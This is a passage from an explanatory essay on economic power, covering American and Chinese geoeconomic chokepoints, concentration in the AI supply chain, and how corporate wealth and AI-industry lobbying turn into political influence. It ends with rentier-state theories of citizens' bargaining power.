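|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 6.5 (4.6) | 37.2 (26.6) | 4.9 (1.1) |
| Mexico | 13.8 (3.8) | 25.7 (8.2) | 2.9 (0.1) |
| Vietnam | 1.4 (0.3) | 12.0 (1.4) | 6.8 (0.1) |
| Turkey | 1.0 (0.3) | 10.6 (3.0) | 1.2 (0.1) |
| Russia | 0.8 (0.3) | 7.9 (1.9) | 1.8 (0.1) |
| China | 0.6 (0.2) | 4.2 (0.6) | – |
| United States | – | – | 1.0 (0.1) |

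The losses are smaller as a fraction of national income. If profits are a fifth of income, as in the model's standard case, Mexico would lose a little under 3% of its income without American inputs. By this measure, China and the United States can do little harm to each other, because each makes most of what it uses.

Almost all of China's power comes from goods, while finance is an important source of American power. Finance accounts for only 5% of the average country's spending on inputs, but about 40% of the American coalition's power by the formula. The coalition supplies 78% of the average country's imported financial services, and more than 90% in many countries, compared with 54% of all other imports.

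The United States supplies only 22% of the average country's imported finance, so near-total control belongs to a bloc whose members must act together to use it. The United States has some means of making them do so. For example, it has demanded that European banks stop financing trade between Iran and third countries, and banks comply with such demands because their American business is worth more to them than the business they give up.

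These estimates depend heavily on the elasticities, which economists cannot measure well. If σ for goods were 2, as some recent research suggests, instead of 6, the simplest version of the formula would give a loss five times as large for the same shares. If σ for finance were 3 instead of 1.78, the loss from finance would fall by about 60%. The difference in what the two countries supply is therefore much better established than the size of their power.

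### Russia before and after 2022

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western governments imposed sanctions, and Russia prepared for more. It developed its own system for sending payment messages between banks and connected to Chinese systems. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93% to 84%, and that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved. In the simple formula, the fall in share alone reduces that power by about 31%. The rest of the decline came from Russia buying a smaller fraction of its financial services abroad.

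When Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, the coalition cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network that most international payments use, and froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. In April the IMF forecast that Russian output would fall by 8.5% that year. It fell by less than 2% and grew in 2023.

Russia's preparations may explain part of this, but Clayton and colleagues call the evidence for them inconclusive. Two of the four data series they examined show the coalition's share falling. In the third, based on Russia's own reports, the share recovers after a drop in 2014 and then falls to zero, probably because reports are missing. The fourth shows little change. High energy prices and heavy war spending also supported the Russian economy.

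The size of the threat may matter more than the preparations. In the estimates for 2019, losing everything the American coalition sells would have cost Russia about 8% of profits, or 1.6% of national income. Vladimir Putin's government almost certainly valued its aims in Ukraine more highly than that, so the theory itself predicts that it would refuse to withdraw. (The estimate covers only lost imports and leaves out the frozen reserves and lost sales of oil and gas.)

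### China's rare earths and gallium

Rare earths are seventeen metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in cars, missiles and wind turbines. In 2010, when China mined about 97% of the world's supply, its shipments to Japan stopped for about two months during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Prices soared, and companies invested in mines in Australia and the United States.

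China's share of rare-earth mining has fallen to 69%, but it still has 90% of processing, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. In the formula, the logarithm has fallen from 3.5 to 1.2 for mining but is 2.3 for processing. New mines did little to reduce dependence on China when their owners had to send the ore there for processing. The decline in China's dominance of mining has also partly reversed. Akimitsu's concentration index for rare-earth mining rose from 3,768 in 2020 to 5,054 in 2025.

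In April 2025, after the United States raised its tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Within two months, Ford and Suzuki had briefly stopped making some models. China announced wider controls that October, then suspended them for a year in a truce under which the United States cut some tariffs and suspended a new export restriction. Both governments had several reasons to want a truce, and the threat to the supply of magnets was probably one of the strongest.

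That is a large effect for a country whose estimated power over the United States is only 1 log point. The estimate groups rare earths with all other goods, and spending on rare earths is tiny. Akimitsu explains why spending is a poor measure of this kind of power. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a metal makes up 0.1% of the cost of a car, a tenfold increase in its price adds less than 1%. But a carmaker that cannot get the metal at any price, and has no substitute, cannot build the car.

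Such metals are cheap to stockpile for the same reason. A stockpile weakens a threat for as long as it lasts, which may be long enough to find other suppliers or redesign a product. Replacing rare earths entirely is difficult, though. Magnets without them have roughly a tenth of the strength, and recyclers collect less than 5% of old rare-earth magnets. Using less is easier. The US Department of Energy estimates that a doubling of prices would cut the content of the scarcer heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43%.

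Gallium, which goes into specialised chips, is the most extreme case among minerals. China produces 99% of the world's supply. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, and in 2024 it stopped selling either metal to the United States. Gallium prices in the rest of the world then jumped, according to Akimitsu.

Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium, so geology does not explain China's position. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production when cheaper Chinese gallium arrived. One assessment that Akimitsu cites puts the potential supply from existing bauxite and zinc processing at five times current production. China's near-total control therefore lasts only while it is uneconomic for others to compete,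 and the export restrictions have made competing more attractive. Since 2023, companies have announced gallium recovery projects in six countries.

China's share of processing also exceeds its share of reserves for other minerals. It has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but does 93% of the processing, and it has about 1% of cobalt reserves but does 79% of the refining. Governments can build refineries elsewhere, but an established producer can cut its prices until a new competitor fails. Private investors may therefore want a guaranteed price or buyer before they build. Opening a new mine often takes more than a decade.

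### The AI supply chain

Akimitsu measured concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain, with data as of July 2026. The table shows the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each stage, and American regulators treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Stage | Leading supplier | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | 10,000 |
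| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | Taiwan | 92% | – |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | 90% | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms | 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | Three largest firms | 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of leading AI models | Largest developer | 19% | about 1,150 |

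Concentration is high among the suppliers of machines, chips and minerals, and low among AI developers, whose revenue and market power get most of the public attention. Some of the figures are more reliable than others. The 92% for Taiwan comes from research published in 2021, before the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona. The figure for AI models comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many developers' models.

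Near-total control of an input does not require a large economy. The Netherlands produces about 1% of world output and Taiwan less than 1%. But small countries may have little freedom to use the chokepoints they control. ASML's machines depend on mirrors from the German company Zeiss and light sources from ASML's subsidiary in California. The Netherlands and Taiwan also rely on the United States for their security.

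The United States has used this dependence to keep ASML's best machines out of China. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) ask whether a hegemon should press a company or its government. When many small firms use a rival's network, pressing them one by one works well because each firm ignores the harm its leaving does to the others, whereas a government considers that harm and resists more. This advantage disappears when there is only one company to restrict, as with ASML. A government can also make one industry comply to protect another, so a hegemon that can hurt Dutch farmers could use that threat to make the Dutch government restrict sales of chip machines.

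American controls on chip sales to China may help preserve American power over third countries, as well as slow Chinese growth. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *The Great Game* (2026) models two hegemons that sell inputs to each other and compete for power over third countries. If Chinese AI is a close substitute for American AI, a country that loses access to one can turn to the other. In that case, selling chips that help Chinese firms build better AI reduces American power over third countries. The United States gains from restricting those sales if the power it keeps is worth more than the lost revenue. If the two countries' products serve different needs, this motive for restrictions is weak, and both countries do better by trading.

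OpenRouter data suggest that Chinese and American AI models are close substitutes, at least for the platform's users. In July 2026, freely downloadable Chinese models drew about 66% of its activity, and American developers' models drew 33%. In the theoretical model, close substitutability strengthens the motive for containment, but it also means that many users already have an alternative.

The United States and China control different chokepoints, so each can retaliate. China announced its ban on gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The formula counts only the target's losses, not those from retaliation. If China would lose 10 from a chip cutoff but the United States would lose 8 from China's response, the American threat is much less believable than an equally large threat against a country that cannot retaliate.

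### How using the power erodes it

A target that expects threats can prepare for them. Suppose a country's income is 100 with access to a hegemon's inputs and 90 without, and the hegemon always demands the whole difference. If the country developed its own, less efficient inputs, its income would be 98 with access and 96 without.

| | Country keeps | Hegemon gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative, full demand | 90 | 10 | 100 |
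| Country builds an alternative | 96 | 2 | 98 |
| No alternative, demand limited to 3 | 97 | 3 | 100 |

The country builds the alternative because it keeps 96 instead of 90, even though the total falls. The hegemon would do better to promise never to demand more than 3. The country would then keep 97 without building anything, and the hegemon would get 3 instead of 2.

Clayton and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a model of global finance, where a payment system is more useful the more countries use it. In the model, the hegemon takes everything above what a country could earn without it, so each country cares only about how well off it would be if cut off. Every country therefore stops using the hegemon's system completely, and all of them end up poorer than if there had been no threats or defences. The break is total because the model assumes the hegemon takes the whole gain. But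 the problem is more general, since each country that leaves a shared system makes it less useful to those that stay.

Governments and firms do seem to prepare in this way. China and India have built their own payment-messaging systems. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) uses AI to analyze company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and finds that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by increasing their research and development. These calls and reports can also reveal threats that nobody carried out, which trade statistics miss, though companies may exaggerate their plans to reassure investors.

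A small alternative supplier can greatly reduce a hegemon's power. If the hegemon's share falls from 99% to 90%, its power in the simple formula halves, while a further fall to 80% removes only another 15% of its original power. By Clayton and colleagues' own formula, a hegemon with an 85% share still has almost two-thirds of the power it had at 95%, so they overstate the point when they write that its leverage dissipates rapidly at 85%.

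They suggest that the institutions founded after the Second World War, such as the IMF and the body that became the World Trade Organization (WTO), helped the United States make a believable promise to limit its demands, and so keep other countries in its economic system. But once other countries have given up their alternatives, the hegemon has a reason to break its promise and demand the full 10. Rules help only if a country that breaks them suffers for it, and a powerful member can weaken the rules themselves. The United States, for example, blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear new cases.

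## How wealth and business size become domestic political influence

Unlike shareholders, whose votes depend on how many shares they own, adults in a democratic election have one vote each, however rich they are. A billionaire who wants a new law therefore has to change how other people vote or what officials decide. Rich people and companies seek influence deliberately when they give to campaigns, hire lobbyists or buy newspapers, and some rich people run for office. A business can also have influence, called structural power, because the state depends on its investment, jobs or services, even if it never lobbies.

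### Deference without lobbying

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private owners decide what to build, where to build it and how many people to employ. A government can't order them to invest, so it must give them reasons to. Voters blame politicians for unemployment, so a minister who expects a new tax to close factories may drop it before any company complains. Lindblom later compared the market to a prison because the punishment is automatic. Firms that invest less after a tax rise are protecting their profits, and they don't need to coordinate or intend to punish anyone.

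Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein examined this argument with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) and found that some taxes on profits don't discourage investment. Suppose an investment returns 10%, and the government takes 40% of the profits owners spend on themselves but doesn't tax the profits they reinvest. An owner who reinvests 100 of profit gives up 60 of spending this year and can spend 66 next year. The return is still 10%, so the tax gives no reason to invest less. A 40% tax on all profits would cut the return to 6%.

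Once the tax is in force, a government could therefore shift a great deal of consumption from owners to workers without losing investment. But a party that promises such a tax and looks likely to win can cause a slump in investment before it takes office. If there is no tax this year and owners expect the 40% tax next year, investing means giving up 100 now for 66 later, so they spend the money. The basic model also has only one country, whereas real owners may be able to invest abroad.

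In the 2008 banking crisis, a bank's ability to leave a country affected whether the government could make it accept capital. The US Treasury made nine large banks take government capital, including some that did not want it. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke argued in 2014 that the Treasury could insist because these banks earned most of their money in the United States and would face the same regulators for years. The British government could not force HSBC, which earned most of its profits elsewhere and turned the money down. HSBC had more power because it needed Britain less than the American banks needed the United States, much as Hirschman's account of trade would predict.

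### Whose preferences become law

This kind of deference leaves little evidence, so some political scientists compare what different groups want with what governments do. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific policy change. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people with median incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded which large interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether it happened within four years.

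In a statistical model that included all three groups, affluent people and interest groups had substantial influence on policy, and people on middle incomes had almost none. A change that a fifth of affluent people supported became policy about 18% of the time, compared with 45% for a change that four-fifths supported.

Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the questions, or about 90%. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few cases. Omar Bashir (2015) tried Gilens and Page's method on simulated data and found that it tends to greatly understate middle-income people's influence. When two groups' opinions rise and fall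 together, it is hard to separate their effects on policy statistically.

Peter Enns (2015) added that even where the two groups differ in how strongly they support policies, they tend to rank them in the same order. A government that listened only to the affluent would therefore still give middle-income people much of what they wanted. Gilens answered that getting what you want by coincidence is not influence, because if affluent people changed their minds, policy would change with them. He is right about the definition, which matches Dahl's, but the data contain too few disagreements between the groups to show reliably what happens in those cases.

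The affluent in this study are also not very rich. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012. Surveys include too few billionaires for researchers to repeat the analysis on them.

### What donations buy

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment that avoids the problem of telling influence from agreement. Kalla and Broockman ran it with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group e-mailed 191 congressional offices, all of one party, asking each to meet about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. A random third of the e-mails described these members as donors, and the rest described them as constituents.

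| Most senior person who agreed to a meeting | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether a group got a meeting, but a large difference to whom it met. The percentages in the second row represent only 3 of 127 offices and 8 of 64, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The e-mails did not claim that anyone had given to the politician contacted. A general record of giving was enough to help, although Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that staff may have taken "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

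The experiment did not show that meeting a chief of staff leads to a change in the law. Nine members of Congress became sponsors of the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions from both sets of offices, and the bill never came to a vote.

Studies of legislators' votes have mostly failed to find an effect of money. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, surveyed earlier research and found that more than three-quarters of the results were inconclusive or pointed the other way. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, when the federal government was spending nearly $1.8 trillion a year. If donations bought policies at anything close to their value, companies would give far more. The paper concludes that most giving is a form of consumption. Individuals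 provide most of the money, usually in small amounts, and they give more as their incomes rise, as they do to charities.

Such results can hide real influence. If donors give mainly to politicians who would otherwise oppose them, money will seem to have no effect even when it works. A donor can also influence a politician by threatening to fund an opponent, and if the threat succeeds, the donor doesn't have to spend the money.

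Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, gives further reasons why companies might spend little and still get their way. Google spent about 0.02% of its revenue on lobbying in 2014, but a little money may be enough because the public that might oppose a large company on a technical rule is badly organised. Companies can also offer officials jobs after they leave government. Such an offer is believable only if the firm will still exist in a few years, which is why JPMorgan's offers were worth more than Citigroup's in the 2008 crisis. Zingales cites a finding that American regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied, though those banks may differ from others in ways that also affect enforcement.

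He concludes that the way to detect corporate power is to look at what companies get rather than what they spend. But if a large lobbying budget is a sign of power and a small one is a sign of effortless power, no budget could count against the claim that companies are powerful. Favourable laws can also have other causes, such as voter support.

The owner of a television channel can influence voters as well as politicians. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns whose cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with similar towns without it. They estimated in 2007 that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, which would be enough to decide only a very close election, such as the one in 2000.

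Silvio Berlusconi owned Italy's largest private broadcaster and was prime minister three times between 1994 and 2011. DellaVigna and three co-authors found that Italian companies moved advertising to his channels while he was in office, and that companies in heavily regulated industries moved the most. They estimated that his business gained about €1 billion from this shift.

### The loop between market power and political power

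Zingales calls this kind of exchange the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. Money buys political power, which then brings in more money. He argues that market power makes a firm both more able and more eager to influence politics. ProMarket, a blog from Zingales's research centre in Chicago, explains that a firm in a competitive market has no excess profits to spend on lobbying, and would pay the whole cost of winning a favourable rule while its competitors shared the benefit. A dominant firm keeps most of the benefit. It also has more to fear, because voters who resent its prices may support a politician who promises to take its profits away.

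*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) models part of this argument. Two firms sell the same product, choose how much to produce, and lobby a regulator for protection that raises demand for the product. If x is the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the cost of a unit, the two firms together earn 2x²/9, while a single merged firm earns x²/4. A small increase in protection is therefore worth 12.5% more to the merged firm than to the two competitors combined, because competition no longer passes part of the gain to customers.

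Cowgill and colleagues followed American companies through their mergers from 1999 to 2017. They compared the companies' combined lobbying spending before and after each merger, so that adding two budgets together would not count as a rise. After an average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35%. The increase was larger when the companies were bigger or in the same industry. Campaign contributions rose by $4,000 to $10,000, but in some versions of the analysis, this increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

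Companies may merge and lobby more for the same reason, such as a coming change in regulation. To account for this, the economists also compared companies that were more and less exposed to waves of mergers that hit many industries at once, and the result held. They found little sign that companies lobbied more beforehand to get their mergers approved. But in 2023 Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani found no strong relation between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. Both studies measure what companies spend, so they test only half of Zingales's loop. Evidence for the other half, in which influence creates more market power, comes mainly from individual cases.

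Whether the loop compounds depends on how strong each round is. Suppose that every percentage point of market share brings enough political favour to gain a further k points. One extra point then grows to

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. If k is 0.5, the firm ends up with 2 extra points, and if k is 0.9, with 10. Only when k reaches 1 does the firm keep growing until something else stops it. In this calculation the threshold belongs to the strength of the feedback, so a firm with a small market share could be above it and a near-monopolist below it. Nobody has measured k.

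Zingales thought the loop was getting stronger in the United States, partly because more than three-quarters of industries had become more concentrated over two decades. Whether concentration has risen depends on how economists define a market. Akimitsu cites research that found the median concentration index fell between 1994 and 2019 in narrowly defined product markets, the kind antitrust authorities use.

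### Rival firms, voters and the state

Some of Zingales's examples have turned out differently since he wrote. He pointed out that Congress extended copyright whenever Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse were about to expire. But the copyright on the first Mickey Mouse films expired at the start of 2024, and Congress did not extend it. By then large internet companies were also lobbying on copyright, often against the film studios. Zingales also asked why American regulators had dropped an antitrust case against Google despite a damning staff report. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, although he later declined to make it sell its browser.

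Voters can reject a candidate because of who funds the campaign. In April 2025, Elon Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, and their candidate lost by about ten percentage points. Spending can still matter in contests that voters know less about, such as party primaries.

A state can also destroy or seize a firm, and autocracies face fewer obstacles to doing so. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man, and his company, Yukos, produced about a fifth of the country's oil. After he funded opposition parties, the government arrested him in 2003 and took over most of Yukos through tax claims and a forced auction. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the payments company Ant, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech.

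Zingales therefore wants a state strong enough to enforce the rules but too weak to expropriate whomever it likes. A commentary from the free-market think tank AIER objects that he overlooks the possibility that a government controls companies in practice without owning them. In that case, a dominant firm adds to the power of whoever runs the state. It can also make control easier, since the government has to pressure one company instead of fifty.

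### Samsung, Standard Oil and the East India Company

The Samsung group accounts for roughly a fifth of South Korea's exports. In 2015 its heir, Lee Jae-yong, wanted to merge two of its companies to tighten his control of the group. The merger needed two-thirds of the votes cast by one company's shareholders, and it got 69.5%. The national pension fund held about 11% of that company, so the merger would have failed without its support. Korean courts later found that Lee had paid bribes of 8.6 billion won, less than $8 million, to win President Park Geun-hye's help with his succession. Park lost office, and both she and Lee went to prison.

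Lee deliberately sought influence through bribes, but structural power probably explains why a new president pardoned him in 2022. The government said the country needed business leaders to help it through an economic crisis. Lee's father had also received two pardons. Samsung's importance to the economy has not put the family above the law, however. Lee spent about a year and a half in prison, and in 2021 his family agreed to pay more than 12 trillion won in inheritance tax, one of the largest such bills in history.

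John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil had a much larger share of its market, refining about 90% of American oil around 1880. It gave heavily to political campaigns, and one of its executives made secret payments to politicians, including Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio. Foraker's career ended after a newspaper publisher revealed letters about the payments in 1908. By then Congress had banned corporate donations to federal candidates, and Theodore Roosevelt's government had sued to break up the company, even though its executives had helped to pay for his 1904 campaign. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up in 1911.

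Competitors had already cut Standard Oil's share of refining to about 64% before the break-up. Its profits in 1906 were about $83 million, or roughly 0.3% of national output, so a near-monopoly of one product gave it little control over the economy. The break-up did not reduce Rockefeller's fortune, because he kept his shares in the successor companies and their prices rose sharply.

The English East India Company is a rare example of a firm that became a government. It began in 1600 with a fifteen-year monopoly on trade with Asia. Zingales recounts that when Parliament chartered a competitor, the company's shareholders bought into the rival and forced a merger, and that the company lent the Treasury £3.2 million in return for a renewed monopoly. Lobbying and bribes preserved parts of the monopoly for 233 years.

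In India the company had its own soldiers, and the Mughal empire was losing control of its provinces. The company defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes. Those taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory, so this loop depended on force as well as money. A drought began in 1769, and the company raised its land tax the next year. According to Zingales, more than 10 million people starved, a third of the population, though some historians think the toll was much lower.

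In Britain, the East India Company remained subject to the government. It needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy in 1773, and Parliament attached conditions. A 1784 law put its Indian policy under a board of ministers, and the Crown took over its territory in 1858. The company ruled Bengal because it had an army there and the local state was weak, whereas in Britain it had only money and faced a strong state. Samsung and Standard Oil never had armies, so even at their most powerful they needed officials to act for them.

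### AI companies and elections

Akimitsu cites research suggesting that the cost of computing power, data and skilled staff pushes the AI industry towards concentration, but no developer yet has the market power that Zingales's loop requires. Even so, developers are already spending money to influence politics. According to their federal disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, several times their combined total for 2023, while Meta spent about $26 million.

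Larger sums are going into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It opposes state laws that it thinks would slow AI development. Its main donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In January 2026, it said donors had given or pledged $125 million. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

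The model for this spending is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent about $40 million in 2024 to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had criticized the industry. Brown lost, but he might have lost anyway, since Donald Trump won Ohio by eleven points. Other politicians may still have taken the result as a warning, which can influence votes in Congress without further spending.

AI companies also oppose one another. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had always tried to be "a policy actor and not a political one". The following month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future has much more than that, but the donation means that a politician who supports regulation can now expect money from the industry as well as attacks.

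The industry has had mixed results so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had supported the ban. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Amodei suspects that structural power partly explains the government's stance, because data-centre spending already accounts for a substantial part of American growth. A government that wants growth before the next election has a reason to protect that spending even without political donations.

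### Whether some share of wealth is a threshold

A company has to hire staff and learn the rules before it can lobby, and these fixed costs are worth paying only above a certain size. That size is the clearest threshold in this evidence, and it is far below the size at which a firm could dominate a government. Only 8% of the companies in Cowgill and colleagues' data lobbied at the start of the period. A merger raised the chance that a company would set up its first lobbying office by about two percentage points, and once it had one, it lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years.

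A higher threshold may exist where the state cannot replace what a firm provides. If a bank's failure would stop payments across the country, the government will rescue it almost regardless of who is in office. The threshold depends on the service and on how quickly someone else could take it over. A firm's share of national output is a poor guide to either. Zingales notes that a town's main employer has great influence there even if it sells its products in a competitive market. An employer with that influence might produce a third of the town's output but only a millionth of the country's.

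Amodei compares the largest individual fortunes with GDP. He puts Rockefeller's at about 2% of the American GDP of his day. The same share was about $600 billion when Amodei wrote, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei concedes that this comparison divides a stock of wealth by a yearly flow. Musk's fortune was roughly 0.4% of the total wealth of American households, which was about $180 trillion. Either ratio can show that wealth is unusually concentrated, but not how much political power comes with it. Rockefeller, for example, could not prevent the breakup of Standard Oil.

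Such people also have so much money that other things now limit their political influence: each additional advertisement persuades fewer people, voters and rivals react, and the law forbids buying votes or officials directly. Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 elections, or 0.04% of the fortune that Amodei attributes to him. The whole fortune would have paid for every federal campaign that year more than forty times over. A fortune ten times as large would not bring ten times the influence unless its owner could use it to weaken the other limits, for instance by buying most of the media or gaining a say over who enforces the law.

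Amodei thinks AI could produce fortunes on that scale. He imagines AI companies and their suppliers earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion together. Someone who owned a tenth of these companies would have $3 trillion, about 9% of American GDP in 2026, though a smaller share if AI had made the economy much larger by then. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that power has already become concentrated in his industry "almost overnight, almost by accident". He does not name a share at which democracy would fail. He thinks the danger would be greatest if most people's work also became unnecessary to the economy.

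## What happens to citizens' power when the state no longer needs their work

Amodei's worry about people whose work is no longer needed comes from an old argument about why rulers share power. A ruler needs people to pay taxes, run the economy and serve in the army. People who can withhold their taxes, work or military service can demand something in return, such as the vote, schools or lower taxes. If the ruler finds another source of money and force, people have less bargaining power, and the ruler can refuse more of their demands.

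Parts of the history of the vote fit this argument. Britain conscripted millions of men in the First World War, and in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all adult men, many of whom had been too poor to qualify before. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, mass schooling, which governments provided partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

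A ruler who needs people's work can force them to do it, so this need gives them power only if they can withhold their work and survive the ruler's response. After the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, English peasants gained higher wages and more freedom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tied peasants to the land. The Soviet state depended on its workers but gave them almost no say in government.

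### The threat of revolt

The best-known formal version of the argument is *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They distinguish formal power, which laws and constitutions assign, from actual power, which comes from what people can do by force or by acting together.

In the simplest version of the model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy, and the poor then take everything that is left. If the elite receives a fraction θ of income and a revolt destroys a fraction μ, the poor gain from revolting when θ is greater than μ. A majority that earns 60% of income would therefore revolt only if it expected the revolt to destroy less than 40% of output.

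The elite can try to buy the poor off, but the poor can organise only occasionally, for instance in a slump or after a lost war. If they can do so one year in ten, an elite that hands over 40 in those years and nothing in the others gives an average of 4 a year, so the poor do better with a revolt that would bring them 20 a year. The elite could promise to keep paying, but, like the rising state in the bargaining model of war, it would have no reason to do so once the threat had passed. Extending the vote solves the problem because it turns the poor's temporary actual power into lasting formal power, which lets them set taxes in quiet years too.

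In this model a fall in wages doesn't make the majority weaker. If its share of income dropped from 60% to 20%, revolt would pay even if it destroyed almost 80% of output, because the majority would have less to lose. AI would weaken the majority only by making revolts less likely to succeed. If p is the chance of success and rebels who fail get nothing, revolt pays when

p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

where 1 − θ is the majority's share of income. Suppose a revolt would destroy a fifth of output. A majority with 60% of income needs a 75% chance of success to make it worthwhile, and one with 20% needs a 25% chance. If automated police cut the chance to 5%, revolt would not pay until the majority's share fell below 4%. The calculation treats the majority as one person, whereas real rebels each have a reason to let others take the risk.

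### Governments that live on oil

Oil exporters are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government stops needing its people's taxes. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for a state that receives large payments, or rents, from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi later added that the government receives the money directly and that only a few people help earn it. Scholars summed up the expected result as "no representation without taxation," a reversal of the American revolutionaries' slogan.

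In a chapter of Beblawi and Luciani's *The Rentier State* (1987), Giacomo Luciani distinguished states that mainly distribute income from states that tax their own economies. He defined a distributing state as one that gets more than 40% of its revenue from oil or other foreign sources and spends a substantial share of GDP. He chose 40% to define a category and did not show that politics changes at that level. A state's oil share also depends on what counts as oil revenue. Bruegel (2017) put direct oil revenue at about 67% of government revenue in Qatar, but noted that other revenue in the region's oil exporters is also mostly related to oil.

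Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, objected to such cut-offs because they imply that oil has little or no influence until a state reaches some threshold. He instead measured fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and controlled for its income, its democracy score five years earlier, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of rich industrial countries.

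States that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Kuwait's fuel exports were about 46% of GDP in 1995, and Ross estimates that a share that large lowers a state's democracy score by about 1.6 points over five years. Norway's 13% would lower it by about half a point. Richer states tended to be more democratic, but a state would need five to six times the income per head to offset Kuwait's 1.6 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect.

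Ross found at least limited support for three explanations: oil money lets a government tax people lightly and buy support, it pays for more police and soldiers, and it can make a country rich without the schooling and skilled jobs that help people organise. The tax explanation is closest to the bargaining argument, but not all specialists accept it. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts without bringing democracy, and saw little evidence that taxation there had ever led to demands for accountable government.

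The larger weakness is that Ross's result came mostly from comparing different countries. When he compared each country only with its own past, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

### The dispute over the resource curse

Countries that rely on oil may be undemocratic for reasons that predate their reliance on it. For example, a badly governed country may attract little industry, so oil makes up most of its exports and appears to have caused the bad government. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by following countries over time, with data going back to 1800. Among 53 states that relied on oil or minerals, more resource income went with less democracy in 8, more democracy in 19, and no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no general resource curse.

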